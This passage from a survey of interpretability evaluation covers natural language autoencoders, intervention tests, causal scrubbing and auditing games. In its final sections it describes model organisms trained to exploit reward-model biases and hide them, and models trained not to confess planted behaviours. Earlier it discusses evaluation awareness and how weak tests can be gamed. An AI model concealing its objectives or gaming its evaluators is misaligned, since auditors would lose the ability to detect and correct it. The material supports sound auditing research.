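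| Second half of the description | Error if the reconstructor ignores it | Error if its wording has a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| "the model is deciding to soften bad news" (true) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "the model is estimating the reader's social class" (false) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "the model is apologising for its own mistake" (false) | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the middle column, the score does not reward the verbaliser for giving the true account rather than a false one. In the last column, the second half affects the score, but only through how its wording changes the reconstruction. The false claim about apologising gets the best score because its wording happens to produce a reconstruction slightly closer to h.

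Because the network's weights are fixed, the activation and the rest of the input determine the activation's effect on the output. Someone who can run the rest of the network could therefore work out the activation's role from a description that identifies it exactly, but a person reading the description can't.

The clearest case is a verbaliser that quotes the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, so it could probably rebuild the activation very well from the quoted text, even though the quotation would explain nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as a failure they might have expected. They did see some quotation, but descriptions were limited to under 500 tokens and many inputs were longer, so the verbaliser could not quote those in full.

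The experiment with deleted claims fits this argument. Deleting a false claim did less damage if the claim was far from the topic, as expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness of meaning. If it penalised falsehood itself, further training should have made false claims rarer, and it didn't. However, all the deleted claims were about the input text, not about what an activation does, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about claims like "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

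### How little a false claim costs

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, later tested how much the score depends on single claims being true by changing claims to false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test used a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and covered 1,517 specific claims. The reconstructions were good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended mostly on the description's general topic.

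The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check by Dingeto detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Specific facts may be mostly missing from the activation, since a probe recovered them only about a third as well as the general topic. If so, the verbaliser fills in details it could not have read from the activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had the reconstructor turn different descriptions into activations and checked which result was closest to the real activation. The autoencoder's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with versions of itself that had a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it came closer only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected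 by chance.

The second result is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the autoencoder's own description was true. Most specific claims in such descriptions seem to be false, so some of the contests were probably between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the original to win those. The perfect result against other conversations is more reliable, and it shows how well a description can identify an activation.

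In a more drastic test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. One was first trained on Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other on descriptions that Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
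| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing almost equally well, but one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate, reducing its rate of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

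The reward does remove some kinds of nonsense. In one variation, every summary in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping to identify anything. A false claim that varies with the input can help, so the reward does not train the verbaliser to drop it.

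The false descriptions were partly true, because Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that learned only from the passage about that word reached 0.67, so a few true fragments may account for most of the false descriptions' score. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

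Private codes also appear in experiments. Dingeto trained autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect. Replacing the reconstructor is thus a practical way to expose a code that two models have developed together, though it would miss a false statement that both reconstructors interpret the same way.

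Another option is to reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a language model that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, because vague claims are rarely false. A judge that checks claims against the text also cannot check what an activation does.

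### Steering with an edited description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end the second line on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's real activation at the line break.

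When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Haiku 3.5 changed its rhyme but Opus 4.6 did not.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might make any model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, even though the edit added nothing about odd numbers. This was a toy setting, and small changes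 to the prompt altered the result.

These experiments show that words about a role can affect the reconstruction, and that the activation they lead to can affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept both points, but reply that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, as when researchers replace a model's representation of Texas with one of California and its answer changes accordingly. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading word that led to the same activation. They also offer a weaker reading of the second experiment, in which the push may have acted like an extra instruction that even numbers lose points. On that reading, the experiment doesn't settle whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

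They seem to be right about the score. But the experiments also show that an autoencoder can make a claim about a role easier to test, and Šekrst and Geld propose to use it that way. An engineer could change "soften bad news" to "state bad news bluntly" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction hardly changed, the score would not support the claim. If it did change, the engineer could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its replies became blunter.

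Such a check is hardest for some of the questions researchers most want to answer, such as whether a model privately believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe that belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions indicated such a belief. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The rate changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from this suspicion, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

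Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented artificial wording or benchmark format would also differ between them. The measure also misses cases, since on a test involving blackmail it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model's output openly expressed suspicion.

### What the input text already reveals

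An accurate description may still add nothing to what a reader could learn from the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track their autoencoders' progress. They used these tests to compare autoencoders with each other, not to show that the descriptions were uniquely useful.

The natural control is to give one reader the description and another only the text. Denamganaï works out that someone who has read the conversation can gain from the activation only on claims that the conversation leaves open, such as what the model is planning. Denamganaï's contests used only claims that could be judged from the conversation alone and did not include a reader of the conversation, so they couldn't have shown an advantage.

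Some tests measure only how much of the original text can be recovered from an explanation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild a short text from one activation. A separate model then answered questions about the original using only the rebuilt text. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 0.458 to 0.608 after four rounds of training that rewarded answers of this kind, along with correct names and numbers. The best competing method scored 0.492. But the answers are checked against the original text, so a reader who had that text could answer the questions without the activation. The share of heavily repetitive outputs also rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, so explanations can evidently become more useful to another model while becoming harder for people to read.

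Bazzani and Mossing ran the control by asking Qwen3-8B to name a fact about an author either from a text or from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in that text. They chose three facts that a model might infer from a text but be unable to report: the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model was more accurate when it read the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

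Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was from the descriptions. The descriptions therefore helped a weak reader, but a strong one had less to gain from them. An auditor might still prefer the descriptions to a strong reader's guess, because the auditor wants to know what Qwen3-8B had inferred rather than what one can infer from the text. But the verbaliser is itself a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

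Text-only controls have been harder to beat when the question is why a model did something. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools including natural language autoencoders gave observers no advantage over the exchange alone in predicting the effects of edits to a prompt. In a related task, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge decide from a description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Accuracy improved for only the first 100 training steps. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

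More training made the descriptions worse on two other tests, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One test was whether the descriptions revealed a book's historical period, and the other was whether they mentioned a plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem. The descriptions probably got worse because they have limited space, and information that helps the reconstructor displaces information that helps an auditor.

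The text helps least when the information comes from a model's training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most models, the description revealed the word.

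## Testing a claim by changing the network

A claim about part of a network implies what would happen if that part were changed. If a unit fires on snow and makes the network output "husky", switching the unit off should stop that output, and so should removing the snow from the photograph. Under the interventional criterion, an interpretation is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the network does when someone alters the part it describes or that part's input. According to Šekrst and Geld, researchers have relied on this kind of check for most of the field's short history. They value it because the result doesn't depend on the explanation, whereas a natural language autoencoder is scored by a second network that takes the explanation as input.

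Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, express the criterion as an inequality. Let Δ be the change in the network's score for some output after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change that the interpretation implied beforehand. The interpretation has to satisfy

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for the interventions in a chosen set, where ξ is a tolerance. Faithfulness is therefore relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance, and a researcher has to choose both.

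### Altering the husky network

The table shows what interpretations A ("this unit fires on snow") and B ("this unit fires on huskies") imply about three changes, and what the husky network does after each one.

| Change | A implies | B implies | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the unit off for a husky on snow | "other dog" | "other dog" | "other dog" |
| Replace the snow behind a husky with grass | "other dog" | "husky" | "other dog" |
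| Replace the grass behind a poodle with snow | "husky" | "other dog" | "husky" |

Switching the unit off shows that the network uses it but not what it detects, so this test can't distinguish the two interpretations. It would, however, expose an interpretation that named a unit the network doesn't use. Similarly, when Bau and colleagues switched off four units, a network became worse at recognising ski resorts. The network evidently needed those units, but its accuracy would have fallen just as far if their labels, "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree", had been wrong.

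Changing the background distinguishes A from B, and an engineer can read the unit's activation without knowing the dog's breed. However, pasting in a new background can leave an unnatural edge around the dog, and the network might respond to that edge. The engineer can check for this by pasting in snow from a different photograph, which should not change the activation if A is true.

Mirroring a photograph is enough to refute interpretation D, "this unit fires on dogs that face left". Interpretation C, the list of 4,608 weights, passes every test, so the criterion measures whether an interpretation is true of the network, regardless of whether a person can understand it.

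### Randomising the weights

The crudest intervention is to destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test methods that draw heat-maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. In one experiment, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the new heat-maps with the originals. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned nothing about how images really relate to labels, so its heat-maps should have differed from a normal network's.

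If a heat-map stays the same when the weights change, it can't contain information about the weights. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same heat-maps no matter how many layers had random weights. These heat-maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that traces outlines without a network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

With some other methods, judging the heat-maps by eye was misleading. Viewers could still make out the shape of a bird in Integrated Gradients heat-maps after several layers had been randomised. But the correlation between the old and new heat-maps, taking into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. People expect a heat-map of a bird picture to show a bird, and the photograph alone supplies the outline. In the husky case,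 a method that always traces the animal would seem to support B, but randomising the weights would show that the outline came from the photograph.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with every weight. Failing the test may also prove less than it seems, because the result depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided BackProp then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heat-maps looked different from those of a random network. In an image of a single bird, an accurate heat-map may look much like a tracing of everything visible.

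Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and the random models. A language model labelled items from each autoencoder's dictionary, then tried to use each label to pick out the words that activated the item. In many settings, the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared.

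The labels for the random models may still be true. Each word enters a network as its own list of numbers, and random layers can preserve enough of that list for an item to respond to one particular word. Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may faithfully capture this simple computation. A high score therefore doesn't show that a label describes anything the model learned. Items in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained models, but not in the random ones.

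### Swapping Texas for California

A smaller change can test a more specific claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

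1. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. They traced which features influenced which others on this sentence and grouped related ones by hand. The resulting diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".
3. They fixed the labels and the groups before making any changes to the real model.
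4. They suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led it to give answers that weren't capitals.
5. They ran a similar sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. Returning to the Dallas sentence, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento".

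The last result is the most informative because the prediction was so specific. Damaging a model will often change its answer, but will rarely produce the capital of the state the researchers swapped in. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the result either. Lindsey and colleagues did find such a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "the model reasons in two steps" is true but incomplete.

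The diagram describes the substitute, though, and applies to Claude only if the substitute works in the same way. Šekrst and Geld object that researchers call such a substitute faithful when its outputs match the original's, but two mechanisms can match on every test and work differently inside. The best reply, which they accept, is that Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento", whereas a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features that the researchers manipulated belong to the substitute.

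Lindsey and colleagues add that some of their checks could not have failed. Their technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer must agree with the diagram. After that layer, the diagram may include indirect effects that don't exist in the real model, a problem they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They therefore give most weight to the model's final answers.

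The researchers also found the method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that such a diagram can be right about a model, but it doesn't show how often these diagrams are right.

### Replacing whatever should not matter

Swapping one group of features tests one step of an interpretation. An interpretation of a whole computation also implies that everything it leaves out is irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a procedure for testing all of these implications together.

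1. The researcher draws the interpretation as a diagram and matches each step to a part of the network.
2. The network processes an input. Each part that the interpretation leaves out receives the activation it had on some other input, chosen at random.
3. Each part that the interpretation includes also receives an activation from another input, but only from one that is equivalent according to the interpretation. For example, if a unit supposedly records whether there is snow, its activation can come from any other photograph with snow.
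4. The researcher applies these replacements from the output back to the input, over many inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance survives. A score of 100% means that it performs as well as before, and 0% that it does as badly as when someone shuffles the labels.

Setting an activation to zero is simpler than causal scrubbing, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose units 40 and 41 of a husky network both fire on snow, and either is enough to produce the output "husky". Someone claims that only unit 40 matters. Setting unit 41 to zero changes none of the outputs on the 1,000 training photographs, so the claim seems correct. Causal scrubbing would instead give unit 41 its activation from a random photograph. On the 500 photographs with grass, the unit would then fire about half the time, and the network would wrongly output "husky" for about 250 of them. Accuracy would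 fall from 100% to about 75%, which shows that unit 41 matters.

Redwood Research first tried the procedure on a small model that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. In the researchers' interpretation, three components pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The interpretation scored 88% with an added account of how the first two components get their information, 84% with one for the third component instead, and 72% with both.

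They also studied components that notice a repeated word and predict the word that followed it last time. A simple account recovered only 35% of the performance. When the researchers expanded it to include matches of three words in a row and several extra routes through the network, it recovered 86%.

These percentages are hard to compare because the score tends to fall as an interpretation becomes more specific and permits more replacements. The interpretation "the whole network computes the output" would score 100% even though it explains nothing. One of the researchers later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers.

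Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together. For the husky network, A and B allow exactly the same replacements on the training photographs, and both score 100%. Adding the 200 new photographs, which show huskies on grass and other dogs on snow, should help tell A and B apart, but whether it does depends on what we measure.

With the new photographs, B allows the unit's activation for any husky to be replaced with its activation for any of the 600 husky photographs. The unit fires on 500 of these, so the altered network correctly outputs "husky" five times out of six. It is also right five times out of six for other dogs, so its accuracy is 83.3%, the same as the original network's (1,000 out of 1,200). Accuracy does not drop even though B is false, because the replacements change which photographs the network gets wrong but not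 how many.

If we instead count how often the altered network gives the same output as the original, A scores 100% and B scores 72.2%. The procedure allows either measure, but as with simulatability, we have to compare against the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

A false interpretation can also pass a test because it leaves something out. Some networks contain a rule and a separate part that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, the suppressing part only hurts performance, so an interpretation that ignores it can score better than it should. Redwood Research suggest letting a critic add details to the interpretation and choose the ones that change the score most. This would expose an interpretation that had left out something important.

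Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later concluded that the project's main contribution was its negative results. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that researchers should judge methods by how useful they are for practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the procedure had worked decently on toy models, and thought people avoided it partly because its results kept showing that their explanations weren't very faithful.

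### States that the network never reaches

An intervention can produce behaviour unrelated to how the network normally works. Suppose unit 12 of the husky network fires on snow, but on real photographs its activation never exceeds 10, and its connection to the output has a weight of only 0.01. It then adds at most 0.1 to a total that must exceed 3 for the network to output "husky", and this never changes the result. If an engineer forces the unit's activation up to 400, it adds 4 and triggers the output by itself. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the network uses unit 12 to recognise huskies.

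Madsen and colleagues make the same objection to heat-maps of text that record how the output changes when a word is replaced with zeros or a random word. As with blanked-out pixels, such inputs may never have appeared in the model's training. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene more strongly when the features they swapped in for "Texas" did not represent a US state, and suggest that those features fit less naturally into the model's computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a similar problem with a test that removes from a model's weights the knowledge behind one step of its written reasoning. Removing irrelevant or shuffled content also changed the scores substantially, so some of the measured effect may come from damage to the model.

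Causal scrubbing partly avoids this problem because every activation comes from a real input, but the combination of activations may still be new to the network. In the test of the full interpretation of the bracket model, a single run could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

Another remedy is to train the model on the altered states that researchers will later use to test it. Madsen and colleagues require this for faithfulness and call the requirement "validity". Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in words hidden behind a special mask. Replacing a word with the mask therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on, so the change in its output fairly measures what the word contributed. Edits to the model's internal concepts must similarly stay within ranges that occurred in training.

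The model also has a layer that divides the score for each output word into contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. The score is exactly the sum of these parts, so an engineer can calculate how removing a concept will change it. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

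This remedy doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. It also leaves much of Steerling-8B unexplained, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer can calculate what a concept contributes to the output without knowing how the earlier layers determined that the concept was present.

### Changes that work for the wrong reason

A change can have the intended effect even if the network doesn't normally use what the engineer changed. Researchers often describe a concept as a direction, a pattern of activation across many units, and edit the network by pushing its activation along that direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether succeeding at such edits shows that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

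The first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the activations fairly well.

Nobody knows the true directions in real models such as Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues built handicapped autoencoders for comparison. In one version, the directions were random and training couldn't change them. In another, training could move them only a limited distance from a random start. In a third, the input patterns that activated each item were random. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the handicapped versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

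One likely reason is the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, even a random dictionary can offer some combination that pushes the model the right way. The handicapped versions also weren't entirely untrained. Those with random directions learned when to use them, and those with limited movement could still add a part at right angles to the starting direction, up to 0.6 times the direction's length. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that a trained autoencoder has found something real, though the result doesn't rule that out.

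*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises two problems with this method: changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones. The paper cites a feature that controlled whether a model refused requests. Researchers found it using chat conversations, and it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

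Lee and colleagues also give an example similar to the husky network. A model translating into Spanish has to choose between the masculine and feminine words for "doctor", and one neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male", which would be harmless. Switching the neuron off removes the masculine word in either case.

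Their remedy is to require robust explanations, which still hold on inputs unlike the ones that suggested them. Here that would mean testing the neuron on women who are doctors and men who are not. If its activation follows the profession in these cases, the charge of bias is well supported.

A test is also more informative when the prediction is more precise. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhyme words at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Changing these features there altered the line's final word, but the same change at other positions had no effect. If the change had merely made the model more likely to write a certain word, it would probably have had some effect at other positions too.

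### Several interpretations that pass

More than one interpretation can fit the results of even a careful set of interventions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits, which are small parts of a model that supposedly carry out a particular task. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the full model. Both the original circuit and the smaller one could therefore pass a test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

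Having several interpretations of one network is often harmless. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats interpretations as faithful simplifications of a network's low-level details, and one network can have several. "This unit fires on snow" and the list of 4,608 weights describe the same unit at different levels of detail and don't contradict each other. A problem arises when two interpretations disagree about an input that nobody has tested, as A and B do if all the photographs come from the training set.

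Retraining makes the problem worse. Madsen and colleagues note that models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, and that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts find different sets of features. They therefore fix a library of more than 33,000 concepts before training, so that every model trained this way has the same vocabulary. This makes explanations comparable between models, but limits them to concepts chosen in advance.

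Measures of faithfulness can also disagree because they test different properties. Two common tests for highlighted words are comprehensiveness, which checks whether the model becomes less confident when those words are removed, and sufficiency, which checks whether the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and tedious", and either word is enough for the model to output "negative". Highlighting only "dull" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "tedious" remains when "dull" is removed. In a review that says "not good", the word "not" may be essential but not enough by itself, so highlighting only "not" would give the opposite result.

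*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment on whether such measures track one underlying property. Models were trained to do better on one measure of whether their written reasoning is faithful, then tested on the others. Some of the measures alter the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes, while others alter the knowledge stored in the weights. The two kinds were related, but not equally in both directions, and gains on one text-based measure did not consistently carry over to another. The thesis recommends using the measures together. A claim of faithfulness should also name the test behind it, since "faithful when we delete the highlighted words" and "faithful when we keep only those words" are different findings.

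### Where human judgement remains

Persuasive wording has less influence on these tests because it doesn't change how the network responds. Training a method to write more convincing text won't improve its score. But the method could learn to exploit a weak test, for example by making claims so vague that few changes to the network could count against them.

Researchers still choose which hypotheses to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if they test the wrong ones, they may miss the structure that is there. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand and call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". An appealing story can influence which features researchers group together and which examples they publish, even if every reported intervention is sound.

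People also choose the words of an interpretation, and an intervention may not test all of them. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which is about an internal variable's effect, from semantic faithfulness, which is about whether its label describes it correctly. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. An engineer could predict exactly how removing the variable would change the output and still be wrong about what information the model had used.

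The interpretation "fires on snow" could be wrong in a similar way. Grass and snow also differ in colour, so replacing one with the other doesn't show whether the unit detects snow or any large white surface. A photograph of a husky on a white bedsheet would settle which, but researchers would have to think of the second possibility to try it.

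## Tests in which the true answer was planted

Researchers can know what a correct interpretation should include if they train the network to have a particular property, such as a hidden preference. They then give this model, called a model organism, to investigators who don't know what the property is. In this exercise, called an auditing game, an interpretation method does well if investigators who use it identify the property more often than investigators who don't.

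Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran a small test of this kind with their wolf classifier. They had planted its reliance on snow, so they could count how many students noticed it before and after seeing explanations.

The planted answer is a fact about the model, so this criterion comes closest of all to measuring whether an interpretation leads people to correct answers about a network. A faithful account that nobody can follow, like the list of 4,608 weights, won't help investigators find the planted property, and a convincing but false account will send them after the wrong one. But the game evaluates methods rather than single interpretations. If a method leads investigators to the planted property in 60 models out of 100, someone who applies it to a new model still can't tell whether it has worked.

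### A model with a hidden objective

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a planted objective, and later studies have reused this model. The objective was to produce whatever reward models score highly, even where the scores are mistaken. A reward model is a second network that scores a chat assistant's responses in place of human raters, and the assistant learns partly from those scores.

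According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. These ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to avoiding telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the techniques was to inspect which items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were active. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data, which contained the invented documents.

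Four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

### Agents that replay the game

An AI agent can play the game repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used this game to develop it.

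Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. However, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder trained on the model's own data is only a complicated way of searching that data. If so, a win is weak evidence that the tool can reveal what a model computes.

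They therefore trained a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, only on generic text. They gave it to an agent that had no access to the training data. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd habits was not enough. According to Anthropic's announcement, agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

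This is an improvement, though the agents still lost at least 85% of their games. The set-up also helped the autoencoder, because its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation and so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. The verbaliser might mention reward models whatever activation it receives. Giving it activations from an ordinary version of the same model would test this.

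The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The autoencoder's value depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, and the autoencoder raised their win rate. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

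### Fifty-six models

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour through example conversations in some models and through documents describing it in others. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

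An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool, and it could always chat with the model as well. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
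| Many prompts with the start of the model's reply already filled in | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text, and each has an auxiliary model write the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

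Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered average success by between 3 and 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what word an intermediate layer would produce if the model stopped there, gave little benefit on any type of model.

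Some individual behaviours were exceptions. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that only prompt the model.

Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Confessions are persuasive evidence, and the agent spent its time on these false ones.

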